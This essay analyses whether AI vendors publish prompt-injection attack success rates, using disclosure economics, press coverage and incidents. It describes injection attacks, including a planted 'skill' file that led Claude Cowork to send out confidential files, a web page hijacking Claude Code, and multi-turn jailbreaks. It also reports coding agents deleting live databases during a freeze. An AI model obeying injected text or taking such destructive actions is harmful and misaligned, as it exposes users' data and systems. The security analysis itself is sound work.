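Each time the better vendors publish their rates, buyers think worse of those that have not, until buyers can infer the last vendor's rate. Economists call this unravelling. It does not always happen, so governments may still need to make disclosure compulsory.

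Dranove and Jin's research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), points out that many markets don't work this way. Restaurants, for instance, have not usually shown customers their hygiene reports until regulators required them to.

One reason is that some buyers may not be suspicious of silence. Suppose half the buyers in the example assume that a silent vendor has a rate of 0%, and the other half assume the worst, 10%. The average assumption is then 5%. If sales depend on that average, the vendors with rates of 2% and 4% still publish, but the other three do better by saying nothing.

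*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested voluntary disclosure in a simple game. One player had private information and could show it to a second player or withhold it, and the second player then had to act. The first players showed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the second players to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many second players were not suspicious enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

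A company that tests several AI agents before buying one can learn what it tends to mean when a vendor publishes no attack success rate. A consumer rarely finds out whether such a vendor's agent was easy to attack, so she has little chance to become more sceptical when a rate is missing.

### How the theory fits AI vendors

Other assumptions in the theory fail for AI vendors. A vendor's agent may be safer than a rival's in the browser but weaker in coding, so agents can't be ranked on a single scale. Buyers mostly can't verify a published rate. Publishing also exposes vendors to legal costs, since plaintiffs can quote the number. Dranove and Jin cite work showing that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above a certain quality disclose.

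Dranove and Jin give two further reasons for not disclosing, and both apply well here. First, a seller with a good result today may fear having to publish a worse one later. This fear is reasonable for AI vendors, whose rates can rise as attacks improve. Second, bad news about one product can reduce demand for the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why all cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. Publishing an accurate rate for one browser agent could similarly put people off all of them.

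The theory predicts that the best vendor will be the most eager to publish, and Anthropic fits that prediction. It has published the most detailed rates, and its models have done best on the IPI benchmark.

But a missing rate is a poor guide to which vendor is worst. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's July card, which named its rivals. Meta's Muse Spark did best among the other companies' models. Attackers broke it within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI publishes injection rates for its models, whereas the figures that VentureBeat found from Meta in spring 2026 were for a separate set of guardrails, which cut successful attacks on a public benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. A buyer who ranked Meta below OpenAI for that reason would have been wrong on this test.

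The passage also shows that a vendor who stays silent can't fully control what the public learns. A competitor can publish a rate for its product, and a well-known security writer such as Schneier can pass it on to his readers.

### What the press did with the numbers

In May 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reported that, with thinking on, 31.5% of browser attacks succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. VentureBeat put the 31% in its headline, with the qualifier "before safeguards engaged". The same results could have supported a headline about the 0% success rate with safeguards and thinking off, or about improvement, since the older Sonnet 4.6 had a 50.7% rate without safeguards.

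The article was much more favorable to Anthropic than its headline. Its opening paragraph noted that OpenAI, Google and Meta had given security teams no comparable number, and the article called Anthropic's figure "the one solid piece of ground". It also advised buyers to treat any surface without a published rate as untested, which is close to the suspicion Grossman and Milgrom had in mind. But someone who saw only the headline would have learned an alarming number about Anthropic and nothing about the other companies.

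VentureBeat pointed out that the 0.5% rate applied to Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork. Developers who connect their own software to the model get it without those products' safeguards, so the unprotected rate of 31.5% may be the better guide for them.

Two months later, in July, The Decoder gave Opus 5 a favourable headline based on its zero attack success rate with auto mode on, and mentioned the 3.7% rate without safeguards only in the text. Schneier's headline was also favourable, though he added that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. The more dramatic number made the headline both times, which meant the rate without safeguards in May and the rate with them in July.

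A vendor can also beat its rivals and still get a mixed headline. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better than rivals but fell to strong ones "alarmingly often". Those attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts, while rates for competing models reached 92%.

OpenAI's experience suggests that disclosing little also draws criticism, at least from specialists. When it launched the Atlas browser in October 2025, it mostly referred questions about prompt injection to an older system card. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) called the lack of detail his biggest complaint about the launch. Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, then posted a long account of the defences, but the passages Willison quoted contain no attack success rate.

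Willison had harshly criticized Anthropic's 11.2% rate two months earlier, but in the same post he called the company's approach "the most open-eyed I've seen yet". Anthropic's openness won it some credit even from a critic who thought the product was doomed. It is not known whether any of this coverage gained or lost a vendor customers.

### Whether vendors publish more when the news is good

Anthropic has published some of its best numbers alongside product launches. It reported the roughly 1% rate in a November 2025 post that also announced the opening of Claude for Chrome to everyone on the Max plan. According to Willison, Anthropic's Cat Wu told a conference audience in the summer of 2026 that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" and would soon publish some tests. The announcement about auto mode followed within weeks.

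There is an innocent explanation for this timing, although it looks selective. Anthropic wrote that the improvements informed its decision to widen access. A company that waits for a safer product before expanding will have a good number to announce at each expansion, even if it would also have published a bad one.

Vendors do publish bad results, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8's coding regression and Opus 4.5's 16.7% result. OpenAI's score for resisting known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the share that succeeded rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI published both scores but, according to VentureBeat, did not describe the change as a regression.

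Anthropic seems to have been selective mainly about which results it displayed prominently. It put 0.08% on a help page and "no attack" in an announcement, while the 31.5% was on page 81 of a 244-page card. A user who reads only the help page and the announcement will think the record is better than it is.

Vendors also choose which tests to keep. Anthropic dropped its measure of direct prompt injection from the system card for Opus 4.6, arguing that indirect injection matters more to businesses. VentureBeat found this reasoning sound but noted that dropping the measure made comparisons between years harder. Outsiders can't know whether a discontinued test would have given an embarrassing result.

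A vendor could remove this doubt by committing in advance to publish the same set of rates with every release. Making that compulsory carries a risk, however, because research cited by Dranove and Jin suggests that sellers may test less if tests are costly and they must reveal all results. A drug company might run fewer studies of side effects, and an AI vendor might hire a weaker attacker.

### Whether published rates help attackers

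A vendor could justify not publishing its rates on security grounds. A detailed system card shows which surface is weakest, which settings make it weaker and how much repeated attempts improve an attacker's chances. A criminal could learn from the Opus 4.6 card to target computer use instead of coding.

The usual reply is that attackers can run their own tests. Security companies have shown that outsiders can do this. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* measures attacks on models from every leading provider, including a version of Google's Gemini 4. Promptfoo tested jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and found that the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attack continued over several turns, a result with no equivalent in OpenAI's own card. A capable criminal could buy the same access and learn much the same things.

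A published rate is more likely to help unskilled attackers, who might not bother to test a product themselves and could lose their accounts if they did. But the rate would only show them what to target. They would still need an attack that works, and vendors can keep the wording of successful attacks private until they have fixed the weakness. The details that might help an attacker, such as the surface and the safeguards, are also the ones a buyer needs most. On balance, the case for publishing these details is stronger, and nobody seems to have traced a real attack to a published rate.

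### Who should carry the remaining risk

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, thinks vendors should not pass this risk on to users at all. He argues that "99% is a failing grade" in application security because a motivated attacker will search for the 1% of attacks that work.

Willison also thinks users can't manage the risk themselves. OpenAI advised people to let the Atlas agent use their logged-in accounts only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. He called leaving such decisions to users "an unfair burden". Atlas had a "watch mode", which was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away. When Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site, the agent kept going.

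But a demand for perfect protection would also rule out email, since spam filters miss some phishing messages and people fall for them. The tolerable rate depends on what a successful attacker could reach. An agent with no passwords and no money might be worth using at an attack success rate of 11.2%, while one with access to a bank account might not be at 0.08%. Willison himself lets coding agents browse the web without access to his logged-in sessions, and he praised Atlas for offering a logged-out mode. His argument is therefore strongest against agents that combine private data with untrusted content.

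Microsoft warned users about the risks of its Windows 11 agents without publishing an attack success rate. In November 2025, it began offering testers agents that work in the background with their apps and files. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that malicious content in a document could override an agent's instructions and lead to stolen data or installed malware. An early version told people to enable the feature only "if you understand the security implications", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Agents Malware* (2025) criticised Microsoft for pushing ahead with agents it knew to be risky.

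A harsher reading is that the warning shifts liability to the user. Anyone who turns on the feature has supposedly understood a danger that security experts do not know how to eliminate, so a later loss seems to result from the user's choice.

Microsoft can reasonably answer that the feature was experimental and off by default, that only an administrator could enable it, and that each agent ran under its own account. People should hear about a risk before they volunteer for a test. But once an administrator turns the setting on, it applies to everyone who uses the computer, including people who never saw the warning. The setting also gave agents read and write access to six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures. In newer test versions, Windows asks for consent first by default, which probably protects users more than a published percentage would have.

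Vendors that publish rates say they do so for the public good. Anthropic says it wants to help customers decide and to encourage the whole industry to invest in the problem. The second aim is more convincing because it doesn't depend on ordinary users reading the rates. If large buyers and rival engineers see them, a vendor with a poor rate has a reason to spend money on improving it. OpenAI has published more since Anthropic began, but Anthropic's example may not be why.

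Anthropic's motives are also commercial. It began the same post by announcing that Opus 4.5 "sets a new standard" and ended it by inviting readers to apply for jobs. That doesn't make the numbers less useful, but publishing them can misdirect effort. Dranove and Jin cite work suggesting that when sellers disclose one aspect of quality, they may invest in it and cut back on others. An AI vendor judged on its injection rate might do less to prevent accidents.

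### Who was blamed after real incidents

Two widely reported losses from coding agents were accidents of this kind, with no attacker involved. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a freeze meant to prevent changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Tom's Hardware, the cloud provider Railway's system then wiped the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage.

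Much of the coverage treated the agent as the culprit. Fortune wrote that the Replit agent "admitted" what it had done, and Live Science's headline for *'I violated every principle I was given'* said the PocketOS agent "confesses". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". But a language model's confession is more generated text and may not explain what went wrong. An agent also can't compensate anyone. Stuckey hopes people will one day trust an agent like a competent colleague. Willison responded that he would lend his browser to a friend because the friend would face consequences for abusing his trust, while an AI system faces none.

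Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed companies rather than the agent. He wrote of "systemic failures" among AI and cloud providers, and accused the whole industry of connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making those connections safe. This seems fairer, though his own company had evidently let the agent reach a database that the business depended on.

An attack success rate would not have helped Crane. Eleven weeks before the deletion, Anthropic had reported that no injection attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in its coding test. The test covered the same model doing the same general kind of work, but it measured resistance to attackers, and no attacker was involved in PocketOS's data loss.

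An attacker stole from the Grok-linked wallet, and token holders pursued him. xAI had no known injection rate that anyone could cite.

A developer that volunteers an attack success rate can be criticised with it, even over an attack that the rate did not measure. In January 2026, PromptArmor hid instructions in a file disguised as a harmless "skill" document and got Claude Cowork to send out a user's confidential files. The attack worked on both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5. VentureBeat later wrote that this was the same vulnerability Anthropic had disclosed in its system card for Opus 4.6, where persistent attackers succeeded more than half the time. But that rate came from a different model operating a desktop, with up to 200 attempts per scenario, and Anthropic published it after PromptArmor's demonstration.

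The August attack on Claude Code came less than a month after Anthropic advertised zero successes in 720 attempts. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Anthropic said the behaviour was working as designed. If so, the user is responsible for containing such an attack, and may have turned on auto mode because of the advertised zero.
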